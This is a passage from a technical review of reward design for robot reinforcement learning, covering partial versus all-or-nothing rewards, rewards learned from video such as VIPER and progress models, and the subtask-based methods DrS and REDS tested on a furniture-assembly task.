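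If the target for the average reward lies between the mediocre reward and the best one, reaching it takes at least a constant times q^(−14/13), where q is the starting probability. If the mediocre output instead earns the same reward as the bad ones, reaching the target takes at most another constant times q^(−1). The difference between the two times grows without limit as q shrinks.

The delay is finite, and the theorem guarantees less than the example may suggest. The exponents 14/13 and 1 are so close that q must be about 8,000 times smaller to double the guaranteed ratio between the two times. The ratio in the example is much larger, but the example falls outside the theorem's assumptions because dropping starts at 45%. Shang and colleagues' simulations also started outside those assumptions and showed the same kind of delay.

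Shared features can make the delay worse or remove it. The policy may never learn to finish if raising the score for holding directly lowers the score for finishing, but time spent learning to hold may help if raising one score also raises the other.

The theorem treats holding and finishing as alternatives in a single choice, but a robot arm has to hold a leg before it can screw it in. A reward for holding can therefore bring the arm to states where it can practise the next subtask, a benefit the theorem leaves out. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a limited number of attempts. Shang and colleagues found similar delays in small simulations with sampled gradients, but those simulations still involved only single choices. Popov and colleagues' algorithm did not use the theorem's softmax probabilities either, so the theory suggests an explanation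 for their stalls but does not prove it.

### When partial rewards help

Shang and colleagues also tested their prediction on language models, which produce an answer word by word but usually receive one reward for the whole answer. They added the same pair of instructions to each of 4,000 prompts. In one pair, the model had to start its response with a verb and begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. In another, it had to include exactly 13 numbers and put every word on a new line.

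The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps under two rewards. The partial reward was 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the all-or-nothing reward was 1 only if it followed both. When the model was initially much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, it could end up following only the easier one under the partial reward, but could learn to follow both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two starting probabilities were similar, both rewards tended to work. They found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, using other pairs of instructions.

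In the Qwen experiments, however, the all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither. Success depended on whether the model happened to produce enough fully correct answers early in training.

Unequal starting probabilities did not always cause a stall. With two other pairs of instructions, Qwen quickly learned both instructions in each pair under the partial reward, even though one started out much easier. The all-or-nothing reward failed on one of these pairs. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported the ones they considered representative, so the experiments show that partial rewards can cause a stall but not how often they do.

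If the starting model never finishes the task, an all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing to learn from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with programming problems in an invented puzzle language. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Training made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but improvement stopped after about 100 training steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

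Sun and colleagues succeeded by using the two rewards in turn. They first rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The partial reward could not produce reliable success by itself, but it had made complete solutions just likely enough for the stricter reward to work.

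The same switch gave no clear benefit in Li, Liu and colleagues' *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), which used ordinary programming problems. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the partial reward sped up early learning, but average success on a single attempt ended at 40.9%, against 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. Switching from one to the other partway through training also gave 40.6%. With Qwen3-4B, the partial reward did slightly worse, at 44.2% against 46.4%. The models evidently produced enough complete solutions to learn from the all-or-nothing reward, so the partial reward added little.

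The effect of a partial reward therefore depends heavily on how often the starting policy finishes the task and how often it gets only partway. If the policy never finishes, a partial reward may be the only way to begin learning, though the designers may have to remove it later. If the policy sometimes finishes but gets only partway far more often, the same reward can keep it stuck partway. For a robot, these probabilities also depend on where the episode starts. An arm may almost never stack a brick that starts on the table but stack it fairly often when the brick starts in its gripper, so a reward that stalls training from one starting state may work well from another.

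## How rewards learned from video misjudge later subtasks

An agent can also stall because a learned reward model scores later subtasks inaccurately. Kim and colleagues say earlier methods do this when they give too much reward for picking up the table leg. These methods compute rewards from images in different ways, and each makes its own errors in long tasks.

### Similarity to a goal

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, trained a network on about 90,000 captioned video clips of people working in kitchens. The network converts an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two of them are. The goal is either a picture of the finished task or a sentence describing it, and the reward is

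similarity(next image, goal) − similarity(current image, goal)

The reward is the change in similarity, so holding still gives no reward and a drop in similarity gives a negative one. In one video, a robot putting a hat on a bottle lifted the hat higher than it needed to, and the similarity dropped. That drop correctly penalized a wasted movement, but a useful movement, such as putting a leg down to grip it better, could cause the same drop.

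A single image also does not record earlier steps, and a quarter-turn of a screw barely changes the image. Ma and colleagues tested the reward in simulation on tasks of 20 to 50 steps, compared with 500 for One Leg. A planner that used this reward to choose movements succeeded in 29.7% of trials on one set of tasks and 1.3% on another. Further training on footage from the same simulators raised these figures to 55.2% and 20.0%.

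### Telling expert footage from the agent's

A *discriminator* is a network that estimates the probability that an image came from an expert's recording and not from the agent's. That estimate can serve as the reward. If an image makes up a share e of the expert footage and a share a of the agent's, the ideal estimate is

e/(e + a)

Suppose a held leg appears in 10% of expert frames and 1% of the agent's. An image of one then scores 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91, while an image of a tightened leg, which the agent has never produced, scores 1. The scores are close because the formula measures how typical an image is of experts, and experts pick up legs as reliably as they tighten them.

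Continued training should weaken a stall. If the agent starts holding the leg for 80% of each episode, the score for a held leg falls to 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. ORIL, a 2020 method by Konrad Zolna and colleagues, lacked this correction in tests by Kim and colleagues, who trained it only on stored recordings. Rank2Reward, which Daniel Yang and colleagues published in 2024, trains its discriminator on the agent's own attempts and weights the result by a second network's estimate of how late in a demonstration a frame belongs.

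Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues note in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that discriminators often pick up on features unrelated to the task. If those features let a discriminator recognize every frame from the agent, it rejects them all and gives no guidance on any subtask.

### How predictable the footage is

Escontrela and colleagues proposed VIPER as an alternative. They trained a video-prediction model on expert recordings and rewarded the agent with

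ln p(next frame | recent frames)

VIPER's reward is the logarithm of the probability that its video model assigned to the frame that came next. An agent that moves as the experts did produces frames that the model predicts well, so it gets a higher reward. VIPER came close to expert performance on 15 simulated control tasks. On six simulated robot tasks, it did better than training on the tasks' own sparse rewards.

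Footage can be predictable without showing progress, however. Suppose the model gives the next frame a probability of 0.9 while the arm holds the leg. During insertion, experts make each of four small corrections equally often, so the model gives each a probability of 0.25. The reward per step is then ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for holding the leg and ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39 for inserting it exactly as an expert would.

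Escontrela and colleagues met an extreme form of this problem. When they used every frame from the robot tasks, the model gave high probabilities to footage in which nothing moved, and the resulting policies rarely moved either. Using only every fourth frame helped. They also added an exploration bonus, and in tests on the control tasks the agent's behaviour collapsed without it.

For the robot tasks, VIPER's model used only four frames at a time, taken four steps apart. In One Leg, those frames would span little more than one second of a fifty-second task.

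Situations missing from the training videos also cause trouble. The expert videos of Pong, a table-tennis video game, never showed the opponent scoring. The agent tended to behave erratically once the opponent won a point, and hiding the scoreboard during the model's training made the agent more stable. A dropped table leg would be similarly unfamiliar to a model trained only on successful assemblies.

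### Progress scores and the trouble with elapsed time

ReWiND, a method from 2025, trains a network to score progress. According to Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, the network learns to output t/T for frame t of a successful recording with T frames, and 0 for artificial failures made by altering successful recordings.

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses T-shirt folding to explain why elapsed time makes a poor label for progress. One shirt may land almost flat while another takes a long time to smooth out, so a fully flattened shirt can be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

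They do not report a measurement to support this range, but their timings make it plausible. People usually took one to three minutes to fold a crumpled shirt and 30 to 60 seconds to fold a flat one. If folding takes the last 48 seconds of a one-minute recording, the shirt is flat 12/60 = 0.2 of the way through. If folding takes the last 36 seconds of a three-minute recording, the shirt is flat 144/180 = 0.8 of the way through.

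Minimising squared error pushes the network's prediction towards the average of conflicting labels, here 0.5. Elapsed-time labels also rise during pauses and failed grasps, so the network learns to reward time spent as well as work done.

Subtasks that barely change the image create a different problem. Suppose tightening the leg takes up the last 30% of a recording, with labels rising from 0.7 to 1, and the images all look alike. The network's best output is then about 0.85 throughout, so tightening the leg does not raise the score.

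GVL, a 2024 method, avoids elapsed-time labels by using a *vision-language model*, a general model that takes images and text. It shows the model the frames in shuffled order and asks how much of the task is complete in each. Shuffling presumably prevents the model from simply giving higher scores to later frames.

ReWiND and GVL both have trouble with real failures. Tian and colleagues argue that ReWiND's altered recordings don't accurately represent the mistakes robots make when acting on their own. They also say that GVL's underlying model has seen too few examples of unsafe or careless robot behaviour to judge it well.

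### Do these rewards overvalue the grasp?

Kim and colleagues' published reward curves for One Leg cover only VIPER, DrS and their own method. They say that DrS, which learns a separate reward for each subtask, gives too little guidance within each one, which is a different problem from misjudging later subtasks. Only VIPER's curve, which comes from a single recording, supports the claim about later subtasks. A lower reward in later subtasks also doesn't necessarily mean that the reward peaks at the leg grasp.

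Their other measurements give little support to the claim. Kim and colleagues compared each learned reward with the subtask index on attempts left out of the reward models' training. They report a distance D, which depends on the correlation ρ between the two:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Rearranging gives ρ = 1 − 2D². A correlation of 1 means the reward rises linearly with the subtask index, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means later subtasks tend to receive less reward. The table shows the approximate correlations implied by the published distances.

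| Task | VIPER | Rank2Reward | ORIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Leg, real robot | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Opening a door, simulated | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Pushing a cube, simulated | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Inserting a peg, simulated | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Sweeping a cube, simulated | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

VIPER's correlation is about zero on One Leg and weakly positive on the simulated tasks, whereas a reward that fell steadily from one subtask to the next would have a negative correlation. The policy that produced these attempts was trained on demonstrations and may have reached the last subtasks too rarely for a decline to show. A collapsed discriminator would produce near-zero correlations like ORIL's, but these correlations do not prove that ORIL's discriminator collapsed.

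The table shows that these rewards gave the agent little incentive to move on to the next subtask. But a single correlation is not enough to determine whether the error occurs at the leg grasp or elsewhere.

After 150 episodes of practice with VIPER's reward, the real arm completed an average of 1.25 of the five subtasks over 20 attempts, up from 1.10 before practice. An arm that stalled while holding the leg would have completed three. At that average, at most eight of the 20 attempts could have got that far, so an overvalued leg grasp cannot explain most of the failures.

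The test also put VIPER at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues gave it only small images from the front camera, whereas their own reward model also used a wrist camera. They also turned off VIPER's exploration bonus.

The evidence that the leg grasp is overweighted therefore consists of an assertion and one illustrative curve. Kim and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would compare each method's average reward for holding, inserting and tightening the leg over many recordings.

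### Tests on failed and half-finished attempts

Tan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that progress scores misjudge incomplete work. For Robo-Dopamine, they recorded 60 real-robot attempts at each of three tasks: stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. For each task, 20 attempts succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 20 failed. The researchers then used each model to sort the attempts into these groups.

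| Model | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| VLAC, which estimates progress between two images | 33.9% |
| GVL | 37.2% |
| GPT-5, a general vision-language model | 83.9% |
| Robo-Dopamine, one camera | 83.9% |
| Robo-Dopamine, several cameras | 92.8% |

Tan and colleagues attribute the poor results of GVL and VLAC mainly to the use of a single camera, whose view of objects can be blocked by the robot's hand. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues' own model reached 83.9% with one camera. GVL also relies on a general vision-language model, so part of its gap with GPT-5 may come from how GVL prompts the model for scores.

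The rule for sorting attempts may matter too. Tan and colleagues say they followed the protocol from SARM, in which Chen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if its final score was above 0.8 and its average score over the last third was above 0.6. A model that ranked every attempt correctly could still class successful attempts as failures if its scores were generally low.

The published totals combine half-finished attempts with the others, so they do not show how often GVL or VLAC mistook a half-finished attempt for a success. Tan and colleagues do say that general models such as GPT-5 often mistook near misses for successes.

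The usual test of progress models would not reveal such errors. *Value-order correlation* measures whether a model's scores rise in the order the frames were recorded, typically in a successful video. Robo-Dopamine's best model averaged at least 0.94 on this measure, while GVL averaged at most 0.20. A high value shows that a model can tell early frames from late ones, but not that it can detect a failure.

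Tian and colleagues instead compared models' judgements with people's, using real-robot attempts from the RoboArena collection. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine's model and a version of GVL that used GPT-5. When judging which of two attempts at picking and placing objects was better, the models agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For tool use, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%.

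Part of this disagreement may come from how the attempts were compared. Tian and colleagues added up the scores over each attempt, so a slow attempt could beat a quick one even if every score was accurate. But their videos also show clear errors in the scores themselves. When a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it, the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

The progress models gave too much reward for work that had gone wrong, whereas VIPER, according to Kim and colleagues, gave too little for later work that was going well. Both errors reduce the advantage of finishing properly, so either could contribute to an agent stalling.

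*RARM* (2026) compares the total rewards for failed and successful attempts at folding cloth. An attempt received a reward of 1 each time the model's score for it rose above its previous maximum. Failed attempts received 97% as much reward as successful ones with GVL and 84% as much with Robo-Dopamine. They received 88% as much with *Robometer* (2026), a general reward model that learns from comparisons between attempts, and 50% as much with RARM's own model.

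These percentages may overstate the confusion, because the rule counts new maximums regardless of their size. A failed attempt whose score rises to 0.3 in many small steps can earn as much as a successful one that reaches 1 in fewer, larger steps.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot videos. Each model scored the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A 3 meant good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 4 meant that only one minor requirement was unmet.

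The best model, which Lee and colleagues trained for this purpose, was off by an average of 0.67 points, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. One point separates a near miss from a success, so errors of this size could easily mislead an agent near the end of a task. The general models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The average error does not show whether the models scored partial completion too high or too low. The main results break the errors down by dataset but not by how much of the task the robot completed.

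Many of the benchmark's partial successes are also artificial. Lee and colleagues created them by cutting successful videos short or by pairing a video with an instruction that the robot had only partly fulfilled. Adding shortened videos to the training data reduced the overall error of their smaller model from 1.08 to 0.85. On RoboArena, which contains natural failures, the error stayed at 0.81. A video cut off before insertion shows an unfinished task, but not a leg slipping or entering the hole at an angle.

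Better scores helped robots learn. In tests on a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of each episode and measured success over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward's larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each episode lasted at most 70 steps. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work, and *HELP* (2026) criticises the benchmark for focusing on short tasks and final results.

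Other work from 2026 covers what happens during an attempt in more detail. Robometer's collection of failures includes attempts in which the robot stalls, moves back and forth or stops before finishing. *Event2Reward* (2026) labels periods when progress stops, such as repeated failed attempts to pick up a fork, and moments when a robot loses progress it had made. Software produced at least some of these labels without human checking. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) uses recordings of mistakes and recoveries, but from only two real-world logistics tasks.

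Better prompting may correct some of these errors without new training data. *D&A* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models, when asked only for a progress score, tend to distinguish success from failure but miss the degrees in between. Its method has the model describe the video first, then score that description against explicit criteria. These scores gave proper partial credit, penalised failed attempts and matched or beat those of specially trained reward models.

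## Rewards built on subtask labels: DrS and REDS

A reward model should make fewer errors on later subtasks if it is given the current subtask. DrS and REDS both take this information from labels that divide the task into subtasks. DrS needs a label for the current subtask throughout the agent's training, while REDS needs labelled video only to train the reward model and afterwards infers the subtask from camera images.

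### DrS: one classifier per subtask

Mu and colleagues wanted a reward to learn once and reuse on new objects. A discriminator that separates expert footage from the agent's cannot provide one. Once the agent acts like the expert, every image is equally common in both sets of footage, so the ideal estimate e/(e + a) is 1/2 everywhere and gives a new agent no guidance.

DrS instead separates attempts by how far they got, regardless of who made them. The classifier for subtask k learns to distinguish attempts that went beyond that subtask from attempts that did not. The two groups stay different no matter how skilled the agent becomes, because an attempt that fell short keeps that label.

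In one of their tests, a simulated arm carries an object to a goal point in mid-air. The subtask index k is 0 until the gripper grasps the object, 1 while the arm carries it, 2 once the object is within 2.5 cm of the goal, and 3 when the arm and the object have also stopped moving. If the arm grasps the object and then drops it, the attempt has reached index 1, so its frames become positive examples for classifier 0 and negative examples for classifiers 1 and 2.

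A frame scores well if similar frames occur more often in attempts that reached the next subtask than in attempts that didn't, so nobody has to label single frames as good or bad. While the arm is still reaching, a gripper lined up with the object should score higher than one off to the side. The classifiers also train on the agent's new attempts. If the agent finds a way to score well without reaching the next subtask, those attempts become negative examples.

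The reward at each step is

R = k + α·tanh(D_k)

Here D_k is the output of classifier k for the state the agent just reached, positive for promising states and negative for unpromising ones. The tanh function has outputs between −1 and 1, so the classifier can raise or lower the reward from k by at most α. Mu and colleagues set α to 1/3. The table compares two neighbouring subtasks at the limits of this range.

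| α | Highest reward at k = 1 | Lowest reward at k = 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.40 | −0.20 |

The reward gap between any two neighbouring subtasks is 1 − 2α, so a later subtask always has a higher reward when α is below 1/2.

### What the ranking does not guarantee

The ranking applies to one step at a time, but the agent maximizes its return. Consider the worst case for moving on when α is 1/3. The agent can stay in subtask k and earn k + 1/3 at every step, or spend n steps earning k − 1/3 and then earn k + 2/3 at every step afterwards. Moving on has the higher return only if

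γⁿ > 2/3

With γ at 0.99, n can be as high as 40. Mu and colleagues used a γ of 0.8, which limits n to at most 1. A good classifier makes this case unlikely, because the reward should rise as the agent approaches the next subtask.

Risk is a more serious problem. Ignoring the classifiers, holding earns k per step and reaching the next subtask earns k + 1 per step. If a failure undoes everything and the agent cannot try again, it earns 0 from then on, so trying is worthwhile only if the success probability p is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is 1/2 at k = 1 but rises to 0.8 at k = 4, when the arm has inserted the table leg and is about to tighten it. If a failure undoes only one subtask, the threshold is 1/2 at every k.

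These calculations assume that the episode continues after success. If it ends there, the agent stops collecting reward when it finishes, so holding becomes even more attractive. The success state has the highest reward per step, which is why Mu and colleagues argue that their reward always encourages the agent to reach it. But DrS still rewards the agent for the state it is in, and this form of reward is the most prone to stalls.

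### DrS on new objects

Mu and colleagues tested DrS on three families of simulated tasks from ManiSkill. In each family, they learned a reward with one set of objects and then used it to train new agents from scratch on other objects.

| Task family | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 74 | about 1,600 | 100 |
| Turning a faucet | 10 | 50 | 100 |
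| Opening a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | 200 |

Over five training runs per reward, DrS did better than every other learned reward in all three families. It performed about as well as the hand-written reward on the first two, but not on cabinet doors. Mu and colleagues had removed single-door cabinets from that family because the robot could open them by kicking the side of the door, which it could learn to do with only a sparse reward.

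The simplest reward that uses the labels gives a reward of k at every step, without the classifiers. It had only limited success in the same amount of training, so the agent also needs some guidance within each subtask. ORIL never succeeded on the new objects. Neither did VICE-RAQ, a method that learns to recognize finished states, even though Mu and colleagues allowed it unlimited queries of the true success condition.

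In further tests on picking and placing, agents learned more slowly with two subtasks than with three, and a reward that treated the whole task as one subtask could not train new agents. The exact subtask definitions mattered less. Counting the object as placed within 5 cm or 10 cm of the goal, instead of 2.5 cm, made little difference. A reward that summed the outputs of all the classifiers did much worse than one that added the current classifier's output to the index, perhaps because a plain sum does not guarantee that later subtasks score higher.

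Mu and colleagues also added the subtask index to the output of an ordinary discriminator, which is trained to tell expert behaviour from the agent's. The agent trained alongside this discriminator did about as well as one trained with DrS, but new agents failed to learn from the finished reward. Subtask labels therefore did not remove the need to separate attempts by outcome.

The labels take little work to write in a simulator. For cabinet doors, Mu and colleagues needed only two tests, whether the gripper holds the handle and whether the door is open far enough. These took seven lines of code with one adjustable value. But the program must run the tests at every step of training, which is possible in a simulator because it provides every contact force and joint angle. For real robots, they suggest getting the labels from touch sensors, object tracking or a vision-language model, though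 they consider this need minor because researchers seldom train agents directly on real robots.

### REDS: labels for the reward model only

Kim and colleagues designed REDS for real robots, where DrS is awkward to use. REDS learns from videos of successful demonstrations, with each frame labeled with the index of the current subtask. The benchmark's code provides these labels in simulation, and human annotators provided them for the One Leg task. REDS doesn't need a record of the robot's actions in these videos.

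Each subtask also has a short description, such as "a robot arm picking up the white leg". One Leg has six descriptions for its five subtasks, because the sixth covers holding the leg in place after the task is complete. A robot that finishes can therefore keep earning the top reward if the episode continues, so it has one less reason to stall.

The reward model takes recent camera images and one of the descriptions. CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, converts both into lists of numbers. A *transformer*, a network that handles sequences, combines the images, and a small network then calculates the reward from the combined images and the description. The same image can therefore get different rewards in different subtasks.

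The images cover only the last four observations, which is less than half a second at One Leg's ten steps per second. REDS is context-aware in that its reward depends on the subtask, but it has no lasting memory of what the robot has done. If two moments in a task look alike over that span, the input does not distinguish them.

Training combines three terms. The first makes the reward follow the subtask index, the second makes it rise within each subtask, and the third teaches the model to recognize the subtask.

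### The EPIC distance

The first term uses the *EPIC distance*, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) to compare two rewards without training a policy on either. The distance is zero for rewards that differ only in ways that leave the best policy unchanged, such as potential-based shaping.

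*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes the calculation in two stages. The first removes the effect of shaping from both rewards. The second finds the correlation ρ between the resulting rewards and converts it into the distance D = √((1 − ρ)/2) that Kim and colleagues reported for VIPER, Rank2Reward and ORIL. D is 0 when the two resulting rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 when they have no linear relation, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

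For REDS, the first stage has almost nothing to do. Its reward depends only on the state the robot has just reached, and for such a reward the formula reduces to

R(s) + γm − m − γm = R(s) − m

where m is the average reward. Subtracting a constant does not affect a correlation, as *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) also points out. So the EPIC term simply trains the reward to correlate with the subtask index. That earlier paper had already used EPIC as a training objective, in work on reusing skills a robot had learned before.

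A small example shows what the distance measures. Take one frame from each of One Leg's five subtasks and four possible rewards.

| Reward | Pick up tabletop | Push to corner | Pick up leg | Insert | Screw | ρ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misses screwing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Overvalues the leg grasp | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
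| Falls evenly | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1 | 1 |

For the third row, the index differs from its average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the reward differs from its average by −0.4, −0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the pairs and adding gives 1.4. The squares add up to 10 for the index and 0.4 for the reward, so

ρ = 1.4/√(10 × 0.4) = 0.7

and D = √0.15, or about 0.39.

The second row shows that a reward can have a small distance and still have an important fault. This reward gives the agent no reason to tighten the leg after inserting it, yet its distance is only 0.12. The distance would be even smaller if fewer of the test frames showed screwing.

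Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the distance unchanged, even though it can change the agent's behaviour. For example, subtracting 10 from every reward in the first row keeps D at 0. If success ends the episode, the agent could gain by delaying under the original reward, but after the subtraction it loses about 9 or 10 at every step and has a strong reason to finish quickly.

### How much the theory promises

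Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the *regret*, the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. Kim and colleagues cite this as a guarantee for REDS, but it is weaker than it sounds.

Joar Skalse and colleagues prove in *STARC* (2023) that no measure of EPIC's kind is sound. Roughly, a small distance does not ensure that the agent loses only a small share of the gap between the best and worst returns possible in that environment. If the possible returns differ only slightly, even a small error in the reward can make the agent lose most of what it could have gained.

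A separate problem is that REDS uses the subtask index in place of the true reward, so the theory guarantees, at best, a policy that accumulates a high total index. As with DrS, such a policy may keep holding the leg when insertion is risky. It could still stall this way even if the learned reward matched the labels perfectly and no subtasks were misjudged.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison* also objects that removing the effect of shaping, as EPIC does, can require evaluating a learned reward on combinations of states that were absent from its training data, where its output is unreliable. This matters less here because REDS largely avoids the problem by scoring single states, all taken from its own labelled recordings.

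### Rising rewards and recognizing the subtask

The index stays constant throughout a subtask, so correlation alone gives the reward little reason to rise as the gripper nears the leg. REDS therefore compares an earlier and a later frame of the same demonstration and adds the penalty

max(0, ε − (later reward − earlier reward))

With ε at 0.05, a rise in reward from 0.60 to 0.62 brings a penalty of 0.03, and a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 brings none. The penalty applies only to successful demonstrations, since a later frame of a failed attempt may be no better than an earlier one. Unlike labels based on elapsed time, the penalty doesn't set an exact score for each moment, but it still requires the reward to rise during a pause in a demonstration.

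The last term is a *contrastive loss*, which trains the model to match each stretch of video to the right description and not to the others. If the similarity is 0.6 for the right description and 0.2 for each of two others, the right description's share of the total is 0.6, and the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Raising that share to 0.8 lowers the loss to about 0.22.

When an agent practises, REDS compares the latest images with every subtask description and chooses the best match. It adds a bonus to the scores of earlier subtasks to reduce the chance of moving ahead by mistake. On One Leg, the bonus is 0.05 for each place in the order, so screwing must score more than 0.05 higher than inserting and more than 0.20 higher than picking up the tabletop. This probably makes screwing even harder to recognize, because the model already distinguishes it poorly from inserting, and the bonus favours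 the earlier subtask when scores are close.

A reward that moves on to the next subtask too soon can also spoil training. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar reward but added a check that the gripper is holding the object. Without that check, the reward moved on too soon, and agents often carried an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way.

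### Retraining on the agent's own failures

A reward model trained only on successful attempts may score failed ones inaccurately. Kim and colleagues therefore train an agent with the first version of REDS, collect its attempts and use them to retrain the reward model.

REDS infers the subtasks so that no one has to label all these attempts by hand. Each subtask has a threshold for how well the images must match its description. If the match falls below the threshold, the procedure treats the subtask as failed and gives the rest of the attempt that subtask's label. An arm that drops the leg therefore gets no credit for anything it does afterwards.

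Kim and colleagues set each threshold at the 75th percentile of the similarity scores in expert demonstrations. Taken literally, this puts three quarters of the expert frames below the threshold. A rule this strict could easily reject successful subtasks, which may be why they corrected some of One Leg's automatic labels by hand.

Retraining raised REDS's precision at recognizing subtasks in failed or clumsy attempts from 70.9% to 91.5%, while its precision on expert demonstrations fell slightly, from 94.5% to 92.6%. The test used 50 new recordings of each kind. Agents also learned better with the retrained model.

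### Results on Meta-World

Kim and colleagues first tested REDS on eight simulated robot tasks from the Meta-World collection. They used 50 demonstrations per task and trained agents with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict its environment and trains partly on those predictions. Each result covers four training runs.

Agents learned faster with REDS than with VIPER, ORIL, Rank2Reward or DrS, and had some success on all eight tasks. On three of them (opening a drawer, pushing a cube and pulling a coffee cup), REDS did better than the benchmark's hand-written reward. REDS used only images, while DrS and the hand-written rewards also used information such as object positions.

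These tasks are much shorter than One Leg. Opening a door, for instance, has three labels, but one covers holding the door after it is open, which leaves two subtasks, grasping the handle and pulling. The longest task, inserting a peg, has three subtasks before success. The results show that REDS can guide an agent through two or three subtasks, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so through five.

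Kim and colleagues changed one part of REDS at a time on the door and drawer tasks, with eight runs for each version. Performance fell significantly when they removed the subtask descriptions or the penalty that makes the reward rise. It also fell when they trained the model to output the subtask index itself instead of a value that correlates with it. Concatenating the image features without a transformer was particularly harmful, so the way the model combines successive images seems to matter.

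Results from Yang and colleagues independently support combining an index with guidance inside each subtask. Their system uses a vision-language model to divide the demonstrations into subtasks, so nobody has to label them. On two Meta-World tasks, opening a window and pressing a button, agents given only the index learned slowly and unevenly, and those given only an overall progress score ended with lower success rates. Yang and colleagues did not compare their system with REDS or DrS.

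REDS also worked in some situations outside its training data. Once Kim and colleagues supplied new descriptions, a model trained on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer could be used to train agents to close a door or a window. These agents did about as well as those whose reward model had been trained on the target task, and sometimes better. REDS also worked when the lighting and table position changed, and a model trained on videos of one type of robot arm could be used to train another type.

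### Results on One Leg

For One Leg, Kim and colleagues trained REDS on 300 demonstrations and 200 attempts by a policy that had learned from demonstrations. For each reward, they then trained a new policy on the 300 demonstrations and gave it 150 episodes of practice on the real arm. The table shows the average number of completed subtasks, out of five, over 20 attempts.

| Reward | Before practice | After practice |
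|---|---|---|
| DrS | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| VIPER | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| REDS | 1.10 | 2.45 |

This is a large improvement for so little practice. The arm also beat the 1.8 average of a policy that Heo and colleagues had trained on 500 demonstrations with a sparse reward and no practice. With 20 attempts per reward, luck in individual attempts is unlikely to explain the whole gap between REDS and the others. But Kim and colleagues don't report how much results varied across training runs, and a second run might have gone differently.

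The average of 2.45 falls between the second subtask, pushing the tabletop into the corner, and the third, picking up the leg. Kim and colleagues had criticized earlier rewards for neglecting the fourth and fifth, insertion and tightening. Over 20 attempts, the arm completed 49 subtasks. It could have done this without ever inserting the leg, if nine attempts ended after picking up the leg and eleven ended one subtask earlier. It could also have inserted the leg in as many as 12 attempts, if nearly all the others achieved nothing. The average is the same in both cases, so the experiment shows that REDS got the arm further but not that it solved the problem Kim and colleagues describe.

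The comparison with DrS was also uneven. Kim and colleagues trained its classifiers only on stored recordings, because having an agent practise during that phase would have been slow and potentially unsafe. DrS relies on such practice to find behaviour that exploits the reward and use it as negative examples. Mu and colleagues themselves warn that agents easily exploit rewards learned only from stored data, and they attribute ORIL's failure to this.

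Training on stored recordings may also explain why the DrS reward was nearly flat within each subtask. If a classifier separates the recorded successes and failures too easily, its output becomes large for every frame that resembles a demonstration. tanh(3) is already 0.995 and tanh(5) is 0.9999, so the reward hardly changes as the arm moves closer to its goal.

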